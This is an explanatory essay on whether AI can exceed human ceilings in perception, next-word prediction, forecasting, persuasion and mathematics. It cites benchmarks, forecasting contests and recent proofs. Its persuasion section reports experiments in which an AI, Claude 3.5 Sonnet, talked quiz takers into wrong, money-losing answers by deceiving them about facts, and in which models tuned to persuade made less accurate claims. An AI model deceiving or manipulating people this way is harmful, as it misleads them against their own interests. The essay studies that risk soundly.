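This departure reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose a signal is so weak that a person would be right 69% of the time when both answers are equally likely. If one answer were instead correct 75% of the time, an ideal observer would be right on 77.7% of trials, and someone who shifted only halfway towards the ideal rule would be right on 76.0%. An experiment with enough trials could establish that this person was suboptimal, yet a perfect machine would get fewer than two more answers right in every 100. Rahnev and Denison's review therefore refutes the claim that people are generally optimal perceivers, but it doesn't show that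 there is much room for improvement. The loss from each failure has to be worked out separately, and in word recognition it can be large.

### Good use of a small budget

One explanation for such failures is that they save effort. Falk Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, propose that people choose mental strategies that give the best balance between the quality of the result and the time and effort spent on it. In symbols, a person should use the strategy h, out of those the brain can run, that maximises

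expected value of the result from h − cost of running h

This is the resource-limited optimum applied to the mind, with the price of thinking included.

A model by Edward Vul and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, shows how low such an optimum can be. Suppose that, on the available evidence, option A is the right choice with a probability of 70% and option B with 30%. A mind that could calculate this would always choose A and be right 70% of the time. Now suppose that a person cannot calculate the odds but can imagine outcomes, each of which comes up as A or B with those probabilities. If she imagines one outcome and goes with it, she is right with a probability of

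0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

If she imagines three outcomes and goes with the majority, she is right about 61% of the time. Suppose imagining each outcome takes one second and acting on the decision takes another. With one outcome per decision, she makes 30 decisions a minute and gets about 17 right. With three, she makes 15 and gets about nine right. Imagining one outcome is the better policy when there are plenty of decisions to make, even though her accuracy is then 12 percentage points below the best the evidence allows.

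A computer that could simulate 1,000 outcomes in the same second would choose A nearly every time. Its advantage over her would come from simulating more outcomes, not from being more rational. So evidence that people use their limited computation well is no reason to think a machine with more computation couldn't beat them.

Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube, which can be solved from any starting arrangement in 20 moves or fewer, though the methods the fastest people use take around 50. The shortest solutions have little structure and take an enormous table to store, while the human methods fit in a booklet. The human methods break the problem into subgoals, such as completing one side first. Griffiths argues that subgoals are a consequence of limited computation and not an essential part of intelligence, since a solver with enough computation could plan all the way to the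 end. He thinks this is also why Go experts find some of the moves made by Go programs alien. A program may choose a move because it slightly improves the chance of winning many moves later, without any intermediate aim a person could recognise.

### Predicting the next word

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. People also predict words constantly when they listen. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people could name the next token and judge how likely different tokens were. On both tests, people did worse than even the smaller models of the GPT-3 generation, which dates from 2020. The second test was a little unfair to people because it required putting numbers on their expectations about words, which few have practised, but the first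 test didn't require this skill.

Models have continued to improve since then. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the company's record of how well its models predict a body of text that they did not train on, in this case OpenAI's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of

−ln q

where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model thought had a 50% chance adds 0.69 and one that it thought had a 90% chance adds 0.11.

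| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely options that would be as hard to guess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 |

Like a Brier score, this figure includes some irreducible error, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. OpenAI does not know how much, but a later model reached 0.76, so at least 0.23 of GPT-3.5's 0.99 was avoidable. The company expects further abilities to appear at around 0.7, so it evidently thinks the irreducible error is below 0.76.

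The figures have some weaknesses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which the models improved a great deal through other kinds of training. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens in that time, which may affect the comparison, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Nobody has given people the same test. If people are as far behind on code as they were on ordinary text, their distance from the best possible result is at least as large as the models' total gain since GPT-3.5, and probably larger.

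A small change in this average can matter far more than it seems. Most tokens in a mathematical proof are routine, and even a mediocre mathematician could fill them in. Suppose that one token in 1,000 expresses the idea that makes the proof work. Raising a model's probability for that token from 0.1% to 50% cuts the average by only 0.006, but the model goes from almost never finding the proof to finding it half the time. This may be part of why OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics once their log-perplexity had fallen to about 0.76, and why the company expects smaller gains to bring larger jumps in ability as log-perplexity gets closer to its floor.

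### What makes headroom small or large

One important difference between tasks is how much evidence people must combine. Combining two equally reliable senses perfectly reduces the typical error by 29% compared with using only one, so a person who combined them badly would still not be far behind. Suppose instead that there are 100 independent clues, each with a variance of 100. An estimate that used all of them properly would have a variance of 1. If someone could keep track of only five, their estimate would have a variance of 20 and a typical error more than four times as large. The next word in a text depends on many weak clues of this kind, including grammar, subject, style and what the writer said ten pages earlier.

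Small mistakes also matter much more in some tasks than in others. A slightly wrong weight barely affects a judgement of height, and a slightly long route still visits every point, but one bad move in chess can lose a winning game. In the games they won against Leela, Xiong's rivals needed more than 70 moves on average. If a player has a 99% chance of keeping the win at each move, and a single lapse loses it, the chance of getting through 70 moves is about 49%. An opponent makes this worse by looking for the positions in which a person is most likely to go wrong.

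Quick feedback helps people forecast the weather and reach for a cup. Poker players also get feedback after every hand, but luck obscures most of it. A habit that costs 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand takes about 27,000 hands to detect with reasonable confidence. One that costs five thousandths takes about 2.7 million hands, or three years of playing 12 hours a day. People can play for decades without discovering such a habit. The poker program Cepheus calculated the cost of each choice directly. Bowling and colleagues found that strong players disagreed about some basic decisions, including whether the dealer should make the last permitted raise in the first round. Cepheus almost never makes that raise, even with a pair of aces.

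These features all occur outside games too. A doctor reading a scan may have to combine many faint signs, and a programmer can lose a day to one wrong character. Election forecasting has some features from each side, since polls are few and the outcome may really be uncertain, but forecasters have only a handful of results to learn from.

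## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of a human ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion. Few other claims about a human ceiling are specific enough for experiments to prove them wrong. Forecasting is therefore worth studying closely, even though nobody can calculate the best possible election forecast, because nobody knows the true chance of each result.

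### What a forecasting score can measure

A forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the true chance of the event and q is the forecast. The first term is irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If the true chance is 70%, the lowest possible expected score is 0.21, and a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22.

The floor also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that 70% is only an average, and that half of the events really have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance. Someone who cannot tell them apart can do no better than to say 70% every time, for an expected score of 0.21. Someone who can tell them apart expects

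(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.17

The improvement of 0.04 is the variance of the two true chances around their average. Any information that separates likely events from unlikely ones lowers the floor in this way. Telling the Future, a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes a question for which Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents on the Ethiopian election board's website. Most human forecasters would have had to answer without those results.

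When two forecasters answer the same question, the irreducible error is the same for both and cancels out. A contest can therefore show which of them is closer to the true chance, but not how far the winner still is from it. Contests also need many questions. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected lead of 0.01 in Brier score over one who says 60%, but on any single question the first forecaster either wins by 0.07 or loses by 0.13. A lead of this size would typically become statistically significant only after about 320 independent questions, and most contests between people and AI have far fewer.

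### Markets against simple formulas

The best-known evidence for a low ceiling comes from a comparison of prediction markets with very simple formulas. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, studied more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films. Their formula for a football game was

chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (H − A)/2

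where H and A are the shares of their last 16 games that the home and away teams won, and 0.58 is how often home teams win in general. A home team with 12 wins playing a team with eight would have a chance of about 70%.

Gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008, so they had a strong incentive to predict accurately. The betting market's typical error in predicting the final points difference was 13.3 points, compared with 13.7 for the formula and 14.5 for a model that used only which team was at home. For films, a formula based on the number of cinema screens and web searches was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.0, and the market by a factor of 1.9. Goel and colleagues concluded that extra information soon stops helping, and that there may be severe limits to prediction.

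Scott Alexander objected that sports leagues deliberately keep their teams even, but that explains only part of why the markets' advantage over the formula was so small. The study had already looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one. The markets' typical errors in those games were 13.0 and 13.2 points, against 13.5 for the formula, so their advantage was still small.

His other objection is stronger. In Astral Codex Ten, he points out that knowing which teams were playing and how good they were reduced the error by 0.8 points, and that the market reduced it by another 0.4. The market's improvement was tiny compared with the total error, but it was half the improvement from knowing the teams' records. The second comparison is more informative about skill because most of the total error may be impossible to remove. Neither comparison shows how much more error a better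 method could remove, because the market and the formula may both leave out the same information.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a forecasting tournament on world politics in which prediction markets were more accurate than a simple average of individual forecasts. But team forecasts were more accurate than the markets once the organisers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected for over- or underconfidence. The teams' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, when there was presumably the most left to find out.

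### How much headroom is left

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 study, still thinks the ceiling on forecasting is low. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) considered what would happen if AI went well beyond the best human forecasters. Reeves replied in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday) that most things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather. He expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting over the next couple of years, though he allows that a true superintelligence could be different.

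Reeves does not think this helps Narayanan and Kapoor. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that requires no skill, so nobody can be better at it than anyone else. A machine's failure to win at Candy Land would not show that it was harmless. He thinks chess, mathematics and programming show what AI will typically do to human performance, and that forecasting is the exception. A ceiling in forecasting would therefore support the first prediction but not the broader view behind it.

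Alexander answered in August with three estimates of how well AI could forecast. He used a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. For each estimate, he assumed that AI would improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance had improved on its predecessor. He also converted each score into the average probability that an AI with that score would give to events that a good prediction market puts at 50% and that later happen.

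| Earlier advance | AI's highest score | Average forecast if the event happens | Expected Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From simple formulas to prediction markets | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| From ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety, a leading team | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| From the best chess players to chess programs | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

The last column follows from Alexander's percentages if the AI and the market are both well calibrated. If the AI's forecasts average 50% with a variance of v, its average forecast for the events that happen will be 50% + 2v. An average of 54% means a variance of 0.02, and the AI's score would be lower than the market's by the same amount. On these estimates, the AI could remove between 8% and 24% of the market's error.

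All three estimates are analogies. The first holds only if another advance of the same size is possible, which Reeves doubts, and the handicap behind the chess estimate depends heavily on how long the human has to think. Alexander also calls some of his conversions napkin maths. Still, an AI far beyond every human team on this scale might only move a forecast from 50% to 56%. Goel and colleagues doubted that differences of a few percentage points would matter much in politics or business, where forecasting is one of many sources of error. Alexander thinks such differences would be valuable, because he usually consults a market to learn whether something is closer to 55% or 75%.

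### ForecastBench and its human baseline

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test the institute runs. Each round has 500 questions. Half are about regularly published data, such as stock prices. The other half come from prediction platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, an example given in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Both halves count equally.

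Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had reached scores that the institute could not statistically distinguish from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms, which no AI had done before. The p-value for a difference between Cassi and the superforecasters was 0.41, so the data show no clear difference, but either side could still have a modest lead that the test did not detect.

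Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, objects to the human baseline. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. They also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are normally central to their work. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is specifically about teams. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That would update the baseline, but Good Judgment expects the round to repeat the same flaw unless people can work as they normally do. Until such a round produces results, ForecastBench supports a claim of parity with individual experts in 2024, but not with the best current teams.

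Good Judgment also complains that models may be copying market prices. On questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench can include the market price in the prompt, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it received. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared scores with and without the price, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 71 by submitting the price unchanged.

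Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Most of these systems added nothing to the market price in their prompts. The comparison was a little unfair, though, because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer.

But the superforecasters could see the price too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". Access to the price raises both scores, so it can't by itself explain why Cassi matched them. Cassi scored 5.7 points more than it would have by copying the price, and the superforecasters scored 4.7 points more.

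In Dominus's figures, the market's Brier score was 0.100 on the 57 platform questions from 2024 that now have answers. The superforecasters, working mostly alone, scored 0.083, which is about a sixth less error. The sample is small, and the result is only just significant when tested on its own. If it holds up, an AI that merely matched market prices would still have obvious room for improvement.

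The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on decisions about American interest rates. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market, while the superforecasters did better. The AI's explanations cited market prices as a starting point. In September 2025 the superforecasters said a rate cut was certain, while the market gave it a little over 90%. The cut happened, but a forecast of 92% that comes true has a Brier score of only 0.006, where 0 is perfect. It would take many such decisions to establish a real difference.

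### Contests on new questions

Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and many AI programs, or bots, answer the same new questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots and then combines the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. In the scores below, a negative number means that the bots did worse.

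| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, has the newest figures. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points is so small compared with the variation between questions that it could easily be luck. Nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

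In the spring, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins tended to be larger. The bots did better than the professionals at predicting numbers and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the formats forecasters usually use for elections and wars. These breakdowns are based on few questions. The human team's forecast was also just the median or average of its ten members' forecasts, which may be less accurate than what they could reach by arguing with one another.

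The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to anyone, so the organisers did not have to recruit skilled humans for the AIs to compete against. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. Two months earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an AI win at 15%. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for about $2,000, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

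This is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals. The people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and a cup has only about 50 questions, so luck has a large effect on who finishes first. Every question was also resolved within four months. But AI forecasts can already be much cheaper and faster. A forecast by human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, one of the start-ups, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

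AI does less well on some kinds of question that these contests leave out. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten in November that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. A conditional question might ask how likely a stock-market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. Such questions are closer to what a government needs to know. Researchers also can't yet test AI properly on forecasts that cover decades.

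Human and AI forecasters have both done badly at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. One unlikely event proves little, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, so their errors are not random. At least some of that error was avoidable, which means the best human forecasters had not reached the lowest possible error on this subject.

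### Does adding a person help?

If people and AI make different mistakes, combining their forecasts can beat either of them. For two forecasts a and b of the same event, the Brier score of their average is always

(a − b)² / 4

lower than the average of their two scores. Suppose an AI says 60% and a person says 80%. Averaging them gains 0.01, whatever happens. The combined forecast is then better than the AI's alone as long as the person's expected score is less than 0.02 worse than the AI's.

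Several experiments have found gains of this kind. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, and a 2025 study of groups of 2 to 16 members, in which groups that mixed people and AI beat groups of only people or only AI. AI assistance also improved people's forecasts. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* describes an experiment with 991 people, whose accuracy improved by 24% to 28% with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), assistance helped even when the researchers told the assistant to be overconfident.

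People can forecast better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared people working alone, AI working alone, and people who used AI. The average error was 14.7 for people alone and 5.5 for AI alone. A group that the study calls "automators", who largely followed what their AI did, had an error of 10.4, which was lower than that of people without AI but nearly twice that of AI alone. General cognitive ability predicted accuracy among people who worked alone, but not among those who used AI. The study concludes that traits such as intellectual humility matter more to these partnerships than how well the AI scores on benchmarks.

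The participants in that study were not superforecasters, and most of the positive results come from older and weaker models. To find out whether the best people still add anything, researchers would need to compare a leading AI system with the same system working with a professional. Good Judgment keeps people involved in all its client work, and a forecaster at the start-up Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he treats his company's AI as another professional whose opinion improves his own. Both accounts come from first-hand experience, but neither is a controlled test.

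### Judging the forecasting prediction

The prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting has held so far. The best current evidence is a tie between the ten best bots and ten professionals, on questions that cover much more than geopolitics. But the bots' deficit fell from 20 points to about one in less than a year, and two close results in a row are far too few to tell whether the bots will level off near human performance.

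The review of Metaculus's analyses estimates that leading models gain about 0.9 points a month on its scale. At that rate, models starting from the professionals' level of 35 would reach Alexander's lowest estimate, 56, in about two years and his highest in under five. If there were a ceiling near the human level, scores would instead level off somewhere between 35 and 50 and stay there for years, even as the same models improved at other work and developers gave their forecasters more data and computing time. Alexander expects to have a good idea within a year and a decisive answer within two.

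AI could level off near human performance even if much better performance were possible, so a plateau alone would not show that humans are near the ceiling. Language models learn from what people have written, and forecasting systems often start from market prices that people have set. If these systems did little more than imitate people, they would stop improving at the human level.

Disagreement between good forecasters can help tell these cases apart. If an AI and a human team had the same information and were both at the floor, their forecasts would be identical, because both would give the true chance of every event. If they often disagree, and averaging their forecasts improves on both, at least one of them still has removable error. The mixed groups that beat groups of only people or only AI are therefore evidence against a ceiling at the level of either, at least for the participants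 in those experiments. At a real ceiling, forecasts from very different systems would converge, and neither combining them nor adding new sources of information would improve them. Imitation could also make forecasts converge, so the test is most convincing for systems that have not seen one another's forecasts or the market's.

Anyone looking for a plateau also has to compare scores on the same questions. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters scored 80.3 on questions from prediction platforms, while the nearest AI scored 75.8. By August the superforecasters' published score had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traces the drop to how ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty, as the questions had become harder on average. An AI whose published score stayed flat over those months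 would have been improving.

### Changing opinions

The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret, because most experiments measure opinions, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about getting people to act against their own interests. Even for opinions, whether AI beats people depends on the set-up. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate a social or political issue online with either another person or GPT-4. Some of the debaters received a few facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human of moving its opponent towards its side, but without them it was not significantly better.

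*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people, although the results varied a lot from study to study. Reeves, who expects AI to far exceed people at most things, is also not convinced that it is superhuman at persuasion yet.

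The largest experiments compare AI systems with one another. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. A conversation shifted opinions by about nine percentage points on average, and the most persuasive combination of methods shifted them by about 16. Some of the change remained a month later.

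Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them added only about 1.6 points. At that rate, doubling a nine-point effect would take roughly a millionfold increase. In an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, with about 26,000 people and single written messages from 24 models, the gains from size levelled off even more clearly. The larger models did better mostly because they wrote coherently and stayed on the subject, which the leading models already did nearly perfectly.

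Those results suggest that making models larger will not make them vastly more persuasive. Other methods had more effect. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it which strategy to use did so by up to 27%. The most successful strategy was to pack the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A person can recall only a few relevant facts in the middle of an argument, an obvious limit that a machine does not share.

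A change of opinion in a conversation about politics may not last through a real campaign. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested AI persuasion during the 2024 American presidential race and later elections in Canada and Poland. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, which the researchers estimated was roughly four times the measured effect of recent election advertising. The effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points. People make advertisements, so this is partly a comparison with human persuasion, but a short video cannot answer a viewer's objections. A trained canvasser with the same amount of time would have been a fairer comparison.

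### Acting against one's own interest

One experiment comes closer to the prediction because its participants could lose money. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz that paid for correct answers. Some of them chatted with a persuader who argued for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who could earn a bonus for persuading them. People chose the persuader's answer about 68% of the time when the persuader was the AI and about 60% of the time when it was a human. The AI's lead was larger, at about ten percentage points, when the persuaders argued for a wrong answer.

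So an AI was better than people at talking others out of money, but it did so by deceiving them about the facts, and the quiz takers believed they were acting in their own interest. Persuading someone to pick the wrong capital city is much easier than persuading her to hand over savings she knows she will need. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants with a small bonus, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor specified trained people. An experienced fraudster or salesperson might have done better than Claude.

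The persuasion prediction is therefore largely untested. The opinion experiments cannot refute it, and their signs of a plateau cannot confirm it, because a method that changes few minds about taxes might still be dangerous to someone who is lonely or in debt. An average can also hide the few people who are seriously harmed. If an AI persuaded one person in 1,000 to do something ruinous, an experiment with 1,000 participants would probably include one case or none, but a system that talked to ten million people would cause about 10,000. An AI could do this much harm without being any more persuasive in a single conversation than a skilled fraudster, who can only talk to a few people a day.

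A fair test would compare new models with trained persuaders and vary how much the listener stands to lose. Researchers could give participants money to keep and measure how many knowingly give it up as the amount rises from $5 to $50 to $500. Human resistance would set a ceiling if successive models did better at $5 but only matched the best people at $500, even with special training and unlimited time to talk. If each generation persuaded more people at every amount, that would be evidence against the prediction of a ceiling, even without testing losses more serious than money.

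## Mathematics and professional work: how far AI exceeds people now

AI is already far better than people at mathematics, at least at proving theorems. During 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for years, including the most famous one in the subject. Nobody knows yet whether AI will go far beyond people at forecasting or persuasion.

### The Riemann hypothesis

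The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann posed this problem in 1859 while studying prime numbers. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

where s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum is finite only when the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis was that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½.

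These zeros control how far the primes stray from a smooth estimate. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and Li(x) is the estimate, the hypothesis implies that

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C · √x · ln x

for some constant C. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate is too high by about 38,000, or one in a million. The hypothesis guarantees that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x.

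AI reached the proof in stages. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had failed at the whole problem but had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeros obey the hypothesis, up from 41.6%. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the real parts of all the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a full proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

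Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together, but it doesn't establish whether Claude would have found the right approach alone.

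A mathematician working without AI may also have been close to a proof. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished 900-page proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, calls it credible and without major gaps, though other mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds up, a person could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and AI's advantage on this problem was mainly speed.

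### What is new in the methods

Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof combines many ideas that people had "toyed with" but never put together. At first glance, he thinks Alpöge and Claude's proof uses "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough and how much is existing technique. Many mathematicians had expected that any proof would need a new theory. If this one uses only familiar tools, people already had what they needed but didn't see how to combine it, which would suggest there is room to do mathematics better than people do now.

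The proof was hard to read at first. Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines, thezvi reports in *AI #196*. Some of the world's leading mathematicians are starting to understand the argument, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

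There is clearer testimony to originality in the case of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Imagine giving each town on a map one of many colours. Every road has a rule under which the colour of the town at one end fixes the colour of the town at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because one can colour a single town, follow the roads, and start again with another colour if the rules clash. The conjecture is that this becomes extremely hard once the best colouring breaks even a few rules. With enough colours, finding one that obeys just 1% of the rules is NP-hard even when another obeys 99%. (An NP-hard problem has no fast general solution unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most experts doubt that.)

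OpenAI released an AI's proof of the conjecture on 6 October, with a version in Lean, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. People had posed the question and spent two decades working out what would follow from the answer.

One consequence is that people had already found a fast method with the best possible guarantee for a related problem. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two groups that separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best possible split. Other researchers later proved that no fast method can guarantee more if the Unique Games Conjecture is true and P ≠ NP. So an AI has now shown that, if P ≠ NP, even a superintelligence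 could not find a fast method with a better guarantee.

### Why checkable answers help

A checker like Lean makes it worthwhile to try many times. Suppose that a model has only a 0.1% chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt. The chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99%

and the checker picks out the valid one. Without it, somebody would have to read thousands of arguments, nearly all of them wrong. Checking also helps during training, because a model earns its reward for a proof that works and not for one that merely sounds convincing. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the real problem, since Lean checks only that the code proves that statement.

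A checker is much less useful for judging whether an idea is worth pursuing. *Terence Tao*, the mathematician's conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses the example of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the solar system but kept the orbits circular. His model predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than the old Earth-centred one. A training process that rewarded accurate predictions would have rejected the better idea, and it took decades for anyone to show that it was better. Mathematicians face a similar problem when they build theories. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but not that the definition will be useful.

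### What board games could not show

Narayanan and Kapoor explain AI's advantage in chess by its speed, but speed does not account for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had 167 years to work on it, with computers, libraries and each other's help. A chess player also picks from a few dozen legal moves, whereas a mathematician may have to invent the objects that a proof is about. These results are evidence, which no board game could have provided, that there is room above what humanity as a whole could do with the tools it had before AI.

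Some of the results were also cheap to produce. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade, and the company says it spent less than $2,000 on each (Willison, 2026). One of them concerned a type of quantum game that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he writes that the result affected him personally in a way that earlier announcements had not.

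Willison also notes that OpenAI has not revealed how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without success. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems and failed, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. These failures matter because even a few problems that only people could solve would refute the claim that AI is better at everything. Still, it has become less plausible that AI was just lucky with a few problems, because OpenAI released another 706 significant results at once in October, as reported by Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

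Understanding AI raises the possibility that this ability does not extend much beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### What GDPval measures

The best-known test of AI on professional work is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 and which covers 44 occupations. Each task asks for a finished piece of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and people experienced in the occupation compare the AI's version with a professional's. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 beat or tied the professional 70.9% of the time, at 11 times the speed and less than 1% of the cost.

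GDPval measures how well an AI carries out a task after somebody has defined it and gathered the material. In a job, that preparation can be much of the work. An accountant may have to discover that two branches record their sales differently before she can start the report her manager asked for. GDPval also does not measure how much harm the AI's failures do. An assistant who outperforms a colleague on seven reports but invents a figure in each of the other three may be worse than no assistant.

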